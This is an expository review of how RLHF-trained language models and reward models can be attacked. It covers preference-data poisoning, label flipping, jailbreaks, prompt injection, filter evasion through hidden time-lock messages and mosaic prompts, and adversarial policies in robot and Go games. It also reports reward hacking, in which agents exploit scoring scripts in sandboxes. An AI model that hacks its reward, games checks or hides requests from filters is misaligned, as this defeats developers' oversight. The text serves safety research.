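# Adversarial Exploitation of RLHF-Trained Policies and Reward Models

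## How RLHF works and where an attacker can reach it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an AI system, usually a language model, is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and most large language models since then have been trained with some form of it. RLHF teaches a model to refuse as well as to help, since the comparisons can favour a clear answer to a question about tax and a refusal to explain how to build a weapon. People who want the refused material, or who want to turn a company's model against that company, have a reason to look for places where the training fails, and AI systems can now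 do much of that search for them.

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward model predicts human choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how much people would like the response.

### The pipeline, step by step

Training starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a large body of mostly web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models complete the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the name and then continued with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which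 the Allen Institute for AI trained further from Llama 3.1, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, to write answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from the contractors and the rest from customers trying out earlier models.

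Imitation gives the model examples of good answers but little information about which of two passable answers is better. To provide that information, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so a modest amount of labour produces a lot of preference data. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the feedback was noisy even without tampering. OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these comparisons.

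The last stage, policy optimisation, uses no human labels. The policy answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the probability of answers that score well. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because people influence this stage only through the reward model, any mistake in that model passes into the policy unless somebody notices it and collects new comparisons.

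### The two formulas

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73: roughly 73 people in 100 should choose A. A gap of 3 points gives about 95 in 100. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible.

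The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also constrain scores only for the kinds of answers that people saw. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many different reward models can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, and that reward models tend to generalise poorly to unfamiliar input. An attacker who wants a high score for a worthless answer would do well to search among unfamiliar inputs.

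The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Its objective is

average reward − λ × KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the starting model (normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning), q is the policy in training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p. It is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the answers y that the policy gives, and it is zero if training changes nothing. The number λ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from p. Ouyang and colleagues added this KL penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model, and Casper and colleagues reported that language models trained without one often learn to produce nonsense.

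The objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain, so r(y) − λ log(q(y)/p(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled.

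As a made-up example, suppose the starting model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores compliance 2 points above refusal. The optimal policy then complies 45% of the time with λ = 1 and 86% with λ = 0.5. If the reward model instead correctly scores refusal 2 points higher, compliance falls to about 1.5% at λ = 1 and 0.2% at λ = 0.5. It never reaches zero, because exp(r/λ) is always positive. A weak penalty therefore amplifies the reward model's preferences, right or wrong, while a strong one keeps the policy closer to the starting model. PPO only approximates this optimum, so real policies will differ from the ones the formula gives.

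*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that an answer's reward equals λ times the logarithm of q(y)/p(y), plus a term that cancels when two answers are compared. The policy can therefore train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which also does without a reward model and needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable, the kind of signal a thumbs-up button collects.

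The training process has grown longer since 2022. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one component of it, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and leading developers train each model in many rounds. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes RLHF as still the predominant strategy for aligning language models with human intent, but notes that the annotators who supply the comparisons may themselves be language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that developers keep updating the preference data and reward models, and that an AI judge is cheap to scale but can pass on its own biases. Each new round is another chance for bad feedback to enter training, and an AI judge is another model that an attacker can try to fool.

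### Where an attacker can get in

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Older settings, such as games and robot simulators, usually have a fixed reward function written by the designer, but in RLHF the reward comes from people, by way of a model, and an attacker can interfere with both. The table below sorts attack routes by what the attacker has access to, and gives examples of people and AI systems in each position.

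| What the attacker can do | What it affects | A person in this position | An AI system in this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply feedback | Preference data, and through it the reward model and the policy | A paid annotator or a product user who gives false ratings | A chatbot that does an annotator's rating, or automated user accounts |
| Send the model text | The finished policy | A user who writes a jailbreak, or the author of a web page that hides instructions for any model reading it | A model that writes and refines attack prompts |
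| Query the reward model | The reward model, and any policy that trains on it | A researcher who tries out odd answers by hand | A model that learns from the scores which answers fool it |
| Hold the weights | The whole model | Someone who downloads an open model, or steals a closed one | A search program that uses the model's internals, or an agent that retrains it |

Human feedback is the entry point specific to RLHF. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) describe a hostile annotator who writes prompts, sees two model responses to each, and marks one as better. The annotator cannot write the responses, and the reward model does the scoring during policy optimisation. The corruption therefore has to survive both reward model training and policy optimisation to have any effect. The poisoning experiments test whether it does.

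Product users have had less influence than annotators, at least in the original recipe. Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from customers, up to 200 per user, but their own contractors did the ranking. A malicious customer could affect which questions the training covered, but not the scores. Casper and colleagues warned that cost pressure would push companies to take feedback freely from users, which would let users influence the scores too. Methods like KTO make such data more useful. Image generators show how openly preference data can be collected. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) surveyed 14 text-to-image models, found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 used RLHF, and described preference data as crowdsourced at scale.

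Preference data can still be poisoned when training doesn't use a reward model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an attack that only swaps which answer is marked as preferred, and it applies to both DPO and standard RLHF. AI systems may already be producing some of these labels without any malicious intent. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that knowledge workers were increasingly using chatbots to do their tasks, which defeats the purpose of human oversight.

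Sending text takes the least access, since anyone with an account can do it. Casper and colleagues judged that black-box access, meaning inputs and outputs only, is enough for many attack algorithms. A jailbreak makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, so the attacker need not be the model's user. The attacker can also be a model trained with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker model earns reward for prompts that draw harmful, detailed answers, and almost none for a fluent prompt that drifts from its assigned objective. Safety-trained reasoning models often recognise this task as adversarial and write refusals into their reasoning, so the researchers also had to score the attacker's reasoning for commitment to the attack. Safety training therefore makes a model harder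 to use as an attacker, though the researchers could overcome this with further training.

Few outsiders can query a large company's reward model, but anyone can download strong reward models and probe them for as long as they like. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model using only the scores that such reward models returned, without access to their weights. The attack worked, which shows that access to scores can be enough for an attacker and suggests that keeping a reward model's weights secret is a weak defence if its scores are available.

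An attacker who holds a model's weights also has every other kind of access to it. They can retrain the model, and they can calculate how a small change to the input alters the output, which a black-box attacker must find by trial and error. Casper and colleagues considered the resulting exploits stronger than black-box ones. Rando and Tramèr recount that prompts researchers optimised against open models have also worked on models whose weights are private.

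These entry points are connected, because a flaw in the reward model can hide a flaw in the policy. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an AI attacker to probe both at once. For each attack prompt, it also writes a harmful answer and a safe one, so that the researchers can test the reward model separately from the policy. Sometimes the reward model scores the harmful answer highly although the policy would never produce it. Sometimes the policy produces harmful text but the reward model gives it a low score, so further training can correct the policy. The researchers were most worried by cases in which the policy produces harmful text and the reward model scores it highly, because nothing inside the pipeline then corrects the policy. They called the reward model a potential "single point of failure" and argued that developers should repair it before they retrain the policy. I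 expect that order to matter for any defence that relies on more RLHF.

### Reward hacking needs no attacker

A policy can exploit its reward model without any attacker. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, describes reward hacking as a policy improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts, without improving the outcome people intended. Optimisation itself causes this, and no intention to cheat is needed. For instance, reward models tend to score long answers higher regardless of quality, so a policy trained against one can drift towards longer answers.

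Agents that use software tools give a clearer example of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) puts a model in a sandbox with a command line, where it must produce files that a program will score. The model may find the scoring script, a metadata file or a weakness in how the program reads its output, and may use it to raise its score. Its instructions contain nothing about evaluation or monitoring. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison on a test of this kind, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the same family by reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. The review rightly treats the gap as only suggestive, since it comes from one pair of models under one protocol. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on automatic checks instead of a reward model, so the problem is not limited to learned reward models.

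An outside attacker, by contrast, chooses an input or corrupts some data to make the system fail in a way that serves them. Reward hacking changes the policy's ordinary behaviour, so a developer who reads ordinary outputs carefully has a chance of noticing it. An adversarial weakness may appear only on an input that no normal user would type, in which case routine testing would miss it.

Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, much as a developer would train a policy, but without the KL penalty. Their attack is close to deliberate reward hacking. Ordinary training might also reach the errors that such an attacker finds in a reward model if the penalty is too weak, which is one reason for developers to attack their own reward models.

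### What Casper and colleagues claimed in 2023

Casper and colleagues argued in their survey that a better reward model would not cure both problems. A policy can train on a perfect reward signal, do well at its task, cope with a wide range of situations, and still fail badly against an adversary. They pointed to superhuman game-playing programs that lost to opponents built to exploit them, and to the jailbreaks and prompt injections then being used against language models.

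This can happen because training maximises the average reward over some collection of prompts. If the policy fails on one prompt in a billion, the failure barely lowers that average, however accurate the reward is. But an attacker can send that one prompt every time. Perfect scores for the answers that came up in training provide no information about answers to prompts that never came up.

The survey classified a problem as tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and as fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. It classified adversarial exploitability as tractable because robust optimisation, which trains a model on worst-case inputs as well as typical ones, could address it. It also classified poisoning by individual annotators as tractable, with better annotator selection and quality checks as the remedy. It classified reward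 hacking as fundamental because, as long as the reward model is imperfect, reinforcement learning may lead the policy to exploit its flaws.

The survey's appendix calls its classification of exploitability marginal, because attempts to certify that a model withstands realistic attacks had so far failed in practice. The classification is also in some tension with a neighbouring entry. That entry lists as fundamental, again marginally, the problem that a policy can perform badly in deployment even when every training reward was correct, because deployment inputs will always differ from training inputs. An attacker can be seen as someone who makes that difference as large and as damaging as possible, so it is not obvious why the adversarial problem should be easier.

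These were judgments about the systems and attacks of 2023, and later evidence can weaken them. If exploitability is tractable in the survey's sense, policies trained against strong attacks should become hard to break, rather than just somewhat harder, even for attackers who adapt to the new defences. If reward hacking is fundamental, better reward models should make it rarer but not eliminate it.

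## What theory says about the limits of trained-in safety

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time, the reward model correctly scores that answer 5 points below a refusal, and the penalty weight λ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(−5), or about 1/148. Odds of 1 to 99 become odds of about 1 to 14,700, a probability of about 0.007%. Halving λ squares the factor and lowers the probability to about one in 2.2 million, but not to zero.

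Training has already raised the policy's average score by about 0.05 points, and going from complying 0.007% of the time to always refusing would add only 0.0003. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gain from ideal training always equals λ times the Jeffreys divergence between the starting model and the trained one, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This formula gives the same 0.05 here. The paper also proves that an imperfect reward model does more damage as its errors grow and as λ shrinks, so lowering λ to remove the last harmful answers would increase that damage. In the paper's experiments, PPO fell well short of the theoretical limit, so a policy trained in practice may keep more of its harmful answers than the formula predicts.

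A language model gives some probability to every possible string, so a non-zero probability of complying is not alarming in itself. It matters if an attacker can ask thousands of times or find a wording that raises the odds. Under the formula, training divides the odds of complying by 148 on any prompt where the reward gap is 5, whatever they were in the starting model. If an attacker finds a wording with that gap on which the starting model would have complied 99.9% of the time, the trained model still complies about 87% of the time.

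### Prompts as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about how long such a prompt has to be. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

The model is treated as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The weight of P₋ before any prompt is α, which safety training makes small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and a model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce.

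A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief. If the text so far looks like something the ill-behaved component would write, the model's continuation will draw more on that component. By Bayes' rule,

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Wolf and colleagues call the components β-distinguishable if each new sentence drawn from the ill-behaved one adds, on average, more than β nats of evidence in its favour. One nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.718. If the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000 and each sentence adds one nat, nine sentences multiply the odds by about 8,100 and raise its weight to 45%. Ten sentences raise it to 69%, and fifteen to more than 99%.

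The theorem adds a margin to this calculation. It requires the ill-behaved component to keep an average score of γ or worse, where γ is a negative number, after any prompt whatever. There is then a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's score below γ + ε. In the example, with ε at 0.1, that comes to 13 sentences. The weight enters only through its logarithm, so making the ill-behaved component a hundred times rarer costs the attacker fewer than five extra sentences.

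Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. If the developer starts every conversation with a fixed text telling the model to behave, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to that text. Each refusal also becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to outweigh the model's own replies. Sampling n answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. If β is one nat per sentence, a hundred samples add fewer than five sentences.

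They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody knows how to extract a component from a real model, so they fine-tuned copies to display an unwanted attitude and used those instead. Across two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated β, the evidence each sentence carries, at between 5 and 20 nats and log(1/α) at between 18 and 30. The unwanted component's weight, α, was therefore between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, but a few sentences carried enough evidence to bring out the behaviour. For agreeableness, the fitted values implied that this would take about three sentences, and the model's answers did change at roughly that length. The developer's default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

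The same experiment on the pretrained version of the model gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjectured that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also more sharply distinct from good behaviour, which would make it easier to elicit. If β rises fivefold, an α of 1 in 100 has to fall to 1 in 10 billion to keep the attacker's prompt the same length. They left the conjecture open, and results from two behaviours in one model family are not enough to settle it.

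### Whether real models fit the theorem

As Wolf and colleagues point out, any language model can be written as a mixture, for instance by sorting its training text into good and bad sources. The restrictive assumption is that one component stays bad after every prompt while keeping a fixed weight α. A model might, whatever came before, give each harmful sentence only 1% of the probability that a thoroughly ill-behaved writer would give it. Every harmful sentence would remain possible, but ten in a row would be 100^10 times less likely than from that writer, and the gap would grow with longer runs. No fixed α describes such a model, so the theorem does not apply to it.

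The theorem therefore covers models whose restraint wears off as harmful text builds up in the context. Llama 2 behaved this way in the experiment, which supports the theorem. But expressing a disagreeable attitude is much easier than giving accurate instructions for a weapon, and the ill-behaved component can only supply knowledge that the model has. The scoring also covers only the next sentence, so the result does not directly apply to a long, coherent harmful answer.

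An attacker also has to find the prompt. The proof builds it by sampling from the ill-behaved component, which an attacker does not have. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the models they fine-tuned to stand in for the component produced prompts that worked. They also proved, under an extra condition on how much the evidence varies, that most sufficiently long samples from the component succeed, so the attacker does not need one particular string. Their reply holds for open models, which anyone can fine-tune. Against a closed model, the attacker has to hope that a stand-in built from some other model is close enough, and the theorem does not estimate how much searching would be needed if it isn't.

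*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single set of weights can exactly meet two different requirements on a model's internal behaviour, one for a region of harmful inputs and one for a region of benign inputs. The proof assumes that this behaviour is an analytic function of the input, so its values on any small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. A model that met the harmful-input requirement exactly would therefore have to follow it on benign inputs too. The theorem does not exclude a model that meets both requirements to within a very small error, because an analytic curve can follow one flat line closely, turn steeply, and follow another just as closely.

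### Filters outside the model

If training cannot remove a behaviour, a developer can add a separate program to block bad inputs or outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no such program can reliably judge text by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour. No filter could therefore correctly identify all malware. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have bounded inputs and finite memory, but note that malware detection is also hard in practice.

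Their second argument concerns text of bounded length. For any output the filter allows and any forbidden text, some reversible recoding turns the forbidden text into the allowed output. A user could ask the model to apply that recoding and then reverse it themselves, so a filter that must also catch recoded forbidden text has to block the allowed output too. The same reasoning applies to every output, so such a filter must either allow everything or block everything.

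The proof assumes that the model can carry out any recoding the user describes and that the filter has no information about which recodings the user can reverse. In 2023 models often made mistakes at such tasks, but Glukhov and colleagues observed that a model with a code interpreter would not, and such tools are now common. The proof is weaker in relying on what a user could conceivably have done, because this includes a recoding designed for a single output. A real attacker does not know in advance which outputs will pass the filter, and so would need a general method such as encryption. A developer could block text that looks encrypted, but this would also block some legitimate uses. The proof shows that a filter cannot be both perfect and useful, but it does not establish how often a good filter fails.

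A user can get past a filter that judges every output correctly by splitting a harmful task into harmless pieces, requesting them in separate conversations, and assembling the results. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. The user must know how the pieces fit together, so the method helps skilled attackers more than novices. Glukhov and colleagues propose defenses from computer security, such as controlling who has access and monitoring what each user does over time.

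Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to reach a related conclusion about filters that run faster than the model they guard. Developers want such filters because they use little compute, and because a filter as capable as the model would itself need aligning. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. In the version Ball and colleagues use, the solver must repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to give n.

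The construction hides a harmful request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices, and the attacker replaces these with an encrypted message that looks just as random and can be decrypted only by solving a slow puzzle. The model works backwards from the prompt to recover the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

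Ball and colleagues prove that there are models which no fast filter can protect. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the model decodes hidden messages without being told to. The third assumption is the hardest to accept, because nothing leads an ordinary deployed model to look for a puzzle in the wording of a harmless question. They grant that the model they construct may be contrived. The result is more worrying if the model itself is hostile. In two further theorems, the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes an encryption key, and then even slow filters fail, as long as they cannot break the cryptography.

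Ball and colleagues' result on output filters has a similar structure. For any model, they construct a second model whose outputs are harmful according to a hypothetical judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult, yet no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's. The hidden message defines the harm here, so the theorem covers consequences that are hard to foresee and has little bearing on plainly written harmful instructions. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that no efficient filter is guaranteed to work for every possible model.

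Other defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that no such wrapper can be continuous (giving similar prompts similar rewrites), leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe, all at once. They checked their proofs by computer in the language Lean. Suppose each prompt has a risk score that varies smoothly, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. Safe prompts can come arbitrarily close to the threshold. Since the wrapper leaves all of them unchanged, by continuity it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the threshold, which does not count as safe.

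A prompt exactly on the threshold is a mild failure. To prove that the wrapper lets through clearly unsafe prompts, Bhatt and colleagues need an extra condition: near that point, risk has to rise faster than the wrapper can reduce it. They report that this condition held in two of the three models they tested. Continuity is a modelling choice, because real prompts are strings of separate tokens. A classifier that simply blocks a prompt is not continuous, and Bhatt and colleagues exclude such classifiers from the result, along with output filters, human review and safety training. Checking the proofs in Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a deployed system.

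Some theorems favour the defender. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing, a family of defences that alter a prompt, typically by making several randomly changed copies, and combine the model's responses. Its method then repairs the disrupted prompt, so that ordinary requests suffer less, and it needs only black-box access. Such a guarantee has to assume something about how often the alterations break an attack, so it is more convincing for brittle strings found by computer search than for a persuasive argument in plain English, which may still work after losing a few words.

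### How much feedback an attacker must corrupt

None of these attacks changes the training data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how many false comparisons an attacker would have to add to a clean dataset for training to produce the policy the attacker wants. The attacker knows the data and the training method, and can invent pairs of answers with any features. Rewards are weighted sums of those features and policies are similarly simple, so the mathematics is far easier than for a neural network.

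In standard RLHF, an attacker can provably reach their target by adding enough copies of one well-chosen comparison to the training data. The number of copies proven sufficient grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, because clean comparisons that disagree with the target pull the reward model back towards honest preferences and each added comparison has only a limited effect. If the clean data already favour the target, the attacker need not add anything.

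This is an upper bound, so a poisoned set of a certain size suffices, but a smaller one might also work. Nika and colleagues give a lower bound only for DPO. It equals a quantity that grows with the distance between the starting policy and the target, minus the number of clean comparisons. If that quantity is 1,000 and the developer has 100 clean comparisons, the attacker must add at least 900. If the developer has 1,000 or more, the bound is zero and doesn't rule out a poisoned set of any size. Misleading offline RLHF by adding data may therefore take a large poisoned set, but the theorems do not prove that it must.

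*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a different attacker, who cannot add comparisons but can choose which existing ones to reverse. It considers DPO with the same simple kind of policy. The training gradient is the sum of contributions from all the comparisons, and the paper proves that reversing a label changes this sum by the same amount whatever the policy's current parameters. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each reversal in advance and look for a set whose effects add up to the required shift.

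The attacker provably needs at least g/(2λ) label reversals, where g measures how strongly the clean training objective pulls away from the target policy. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 comparisons that each contribute an average net pull of 0.05λ against the target, g is 500λ, so the attacker must reverse at least 250 labels, or 2.5% of the data. With 100,000 such comparisons, the minimum rises to 2,500 labels, which is still 2.5%. A narrow target that few comparisons contradict has a small g, so it may need few reversals however large the dataset is.

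The two results are compatible. Nika and colleagues bound how many added comparisons are always enough, while Yang and colleagues bound how few reversed comparisons could possibly be enough. In both, the total can grow with the dataset when the clean data conflict with the target. An attacker who can pick the most influential comparisons also gets more effect from each one than an attacker whose false labels land at random. Yang and colleagues describe Nika and colleagues' paper as showing that an attacker needs a poisoned set in proportion to the clean data, but the paper's upper bound doesn't establish that.

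Their attacker is also limited, because the theorems assume that some set of label reversals reaches the target, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general. In tests on real preference data, they chose 7 of 50 labels, or 10 of 401, set the target to the result of reversing them, and then ran their algorithms to recover the chosen labels. These tests confirm that the algorithms can find an attack that is known to exist, but do not measure how many reversals would make a model harmful.

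Using the same mathematics, Yang and colleagues proved conditions under which no attack with K reversals can reach a given target, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. One condition depends on how similar the comparisons' effects on the gradient are. Suppose each reversal shifts the gradient by at most one unit. If all the shifts point the same way, 100 reversals can move it by 100 units, but if no two shifts have a similarity above 0.1 (where 1 means the same direction), they can move it by at most 33. A varied dataset is therefore harder to poison. The resulting certificate covers one target at a time and applies only to these simple policies.

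Training methods can also limit the damage from false labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspect comparisons less weight. In simulations, its relative error was 0.285 with 20% of labels reversed and 0.612 with 40% reversed, slightly lower than that of an older robust method at both levels. The simulations set aside a fifth of the comparisons for validation, with clean labels that a developer under attack may not have. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging n reward models brings the result closer to ideal training, and that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models, but it should help much less against a poisoned label that all of them learned from.

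A developer who collects feedback during training faces an attacker who can respond to each new question. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, analyses an attacker who intercepts the comparisons, reports honestly on behaviour that belongs to the target policy and treats everything else as worthless. The paper proves that the learner ends up close to the target policy. The attacker needs to corrupt few comparisons, because the learner soon concentrates on that policy and requests few comparisons involving alternatives. The proposed defence raises the learner's estimates of uncertain rewards so that it keeps exploring, by an amount that depends on how many comparisons the attacker can corrupt. The guarantee holds only if the attacker corrupts no more than the assumed number, so the developer needs a reliable estimate of it before training begins.

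## Game experiments in which superhuman policies lose to weak opponents

Games are a good test of the claim by Casper and colleagues that a policy can fail badly against an adversary even when its reward signal is perfect. A language model's harmful answer may come from a flawed reward model, but in a game the rules determine who won, and the policy trains on that result.

The experiments use adversarial policies, which are agents trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. The researchers first freeze the weights of that opponent, called the victim. The victim then responds to each situation with fixed probabilities, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and train with ordinary single-player reinforcement learning. The attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much the victim would lose to the best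 possible attacker. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the victim is robust, because a better attacker may exist.

### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play, training against earlier versions of their opponents. The victims had trained for at least 680 million timesteps, and each attacker trained for 20 million. The attackers had access to the victim's actions but not its weights.

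In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up and instead dropped to the ground in a contorted posture. The runner, whose input included the positions of the blocker's joints, fell over without being touched.

To check that the posture caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78% of its games, up from 47% when it could see the blocker. Odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

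The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim toppled in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker did worse than normal opponents. With four-legged robots, the attacker won far less often. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker influencing the victim's input through fewer joint positions (15 values instead of 24). A four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

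They then retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining. The new attacker lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so retraining had at least forced the attacker to make contact.

### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so more training might have removed their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with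 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any board position but could not read its weights. It trained in the same general way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During search, it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, whereas a self-play program uses its own network. The attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished one, and moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

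Wang and colleagues first attacked KataGo with its search switched off. Their attacker, trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games. It took one corner and left stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the scattered stones cancelled KataGo's territory. Because a Go player might dismiss this as a technicality, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost every game.

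They repeated the attack on this patched version and found a different weakness that did not depend on passing. Training the new attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. They also took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each from the last point at which it could still have won, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

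The attacker plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after Wang and colleagues had it play more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

### How the trap works on the board

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside, while KataGo, far ahead on points, plays elsewhere. Finally, the attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

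A human can escape by capturing the small group inside the ring, which is easy because that group has almost no room. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The game results in its training data were correct, but rings of this kind are rare in ordinary play, so the network got little training in judging them properly.

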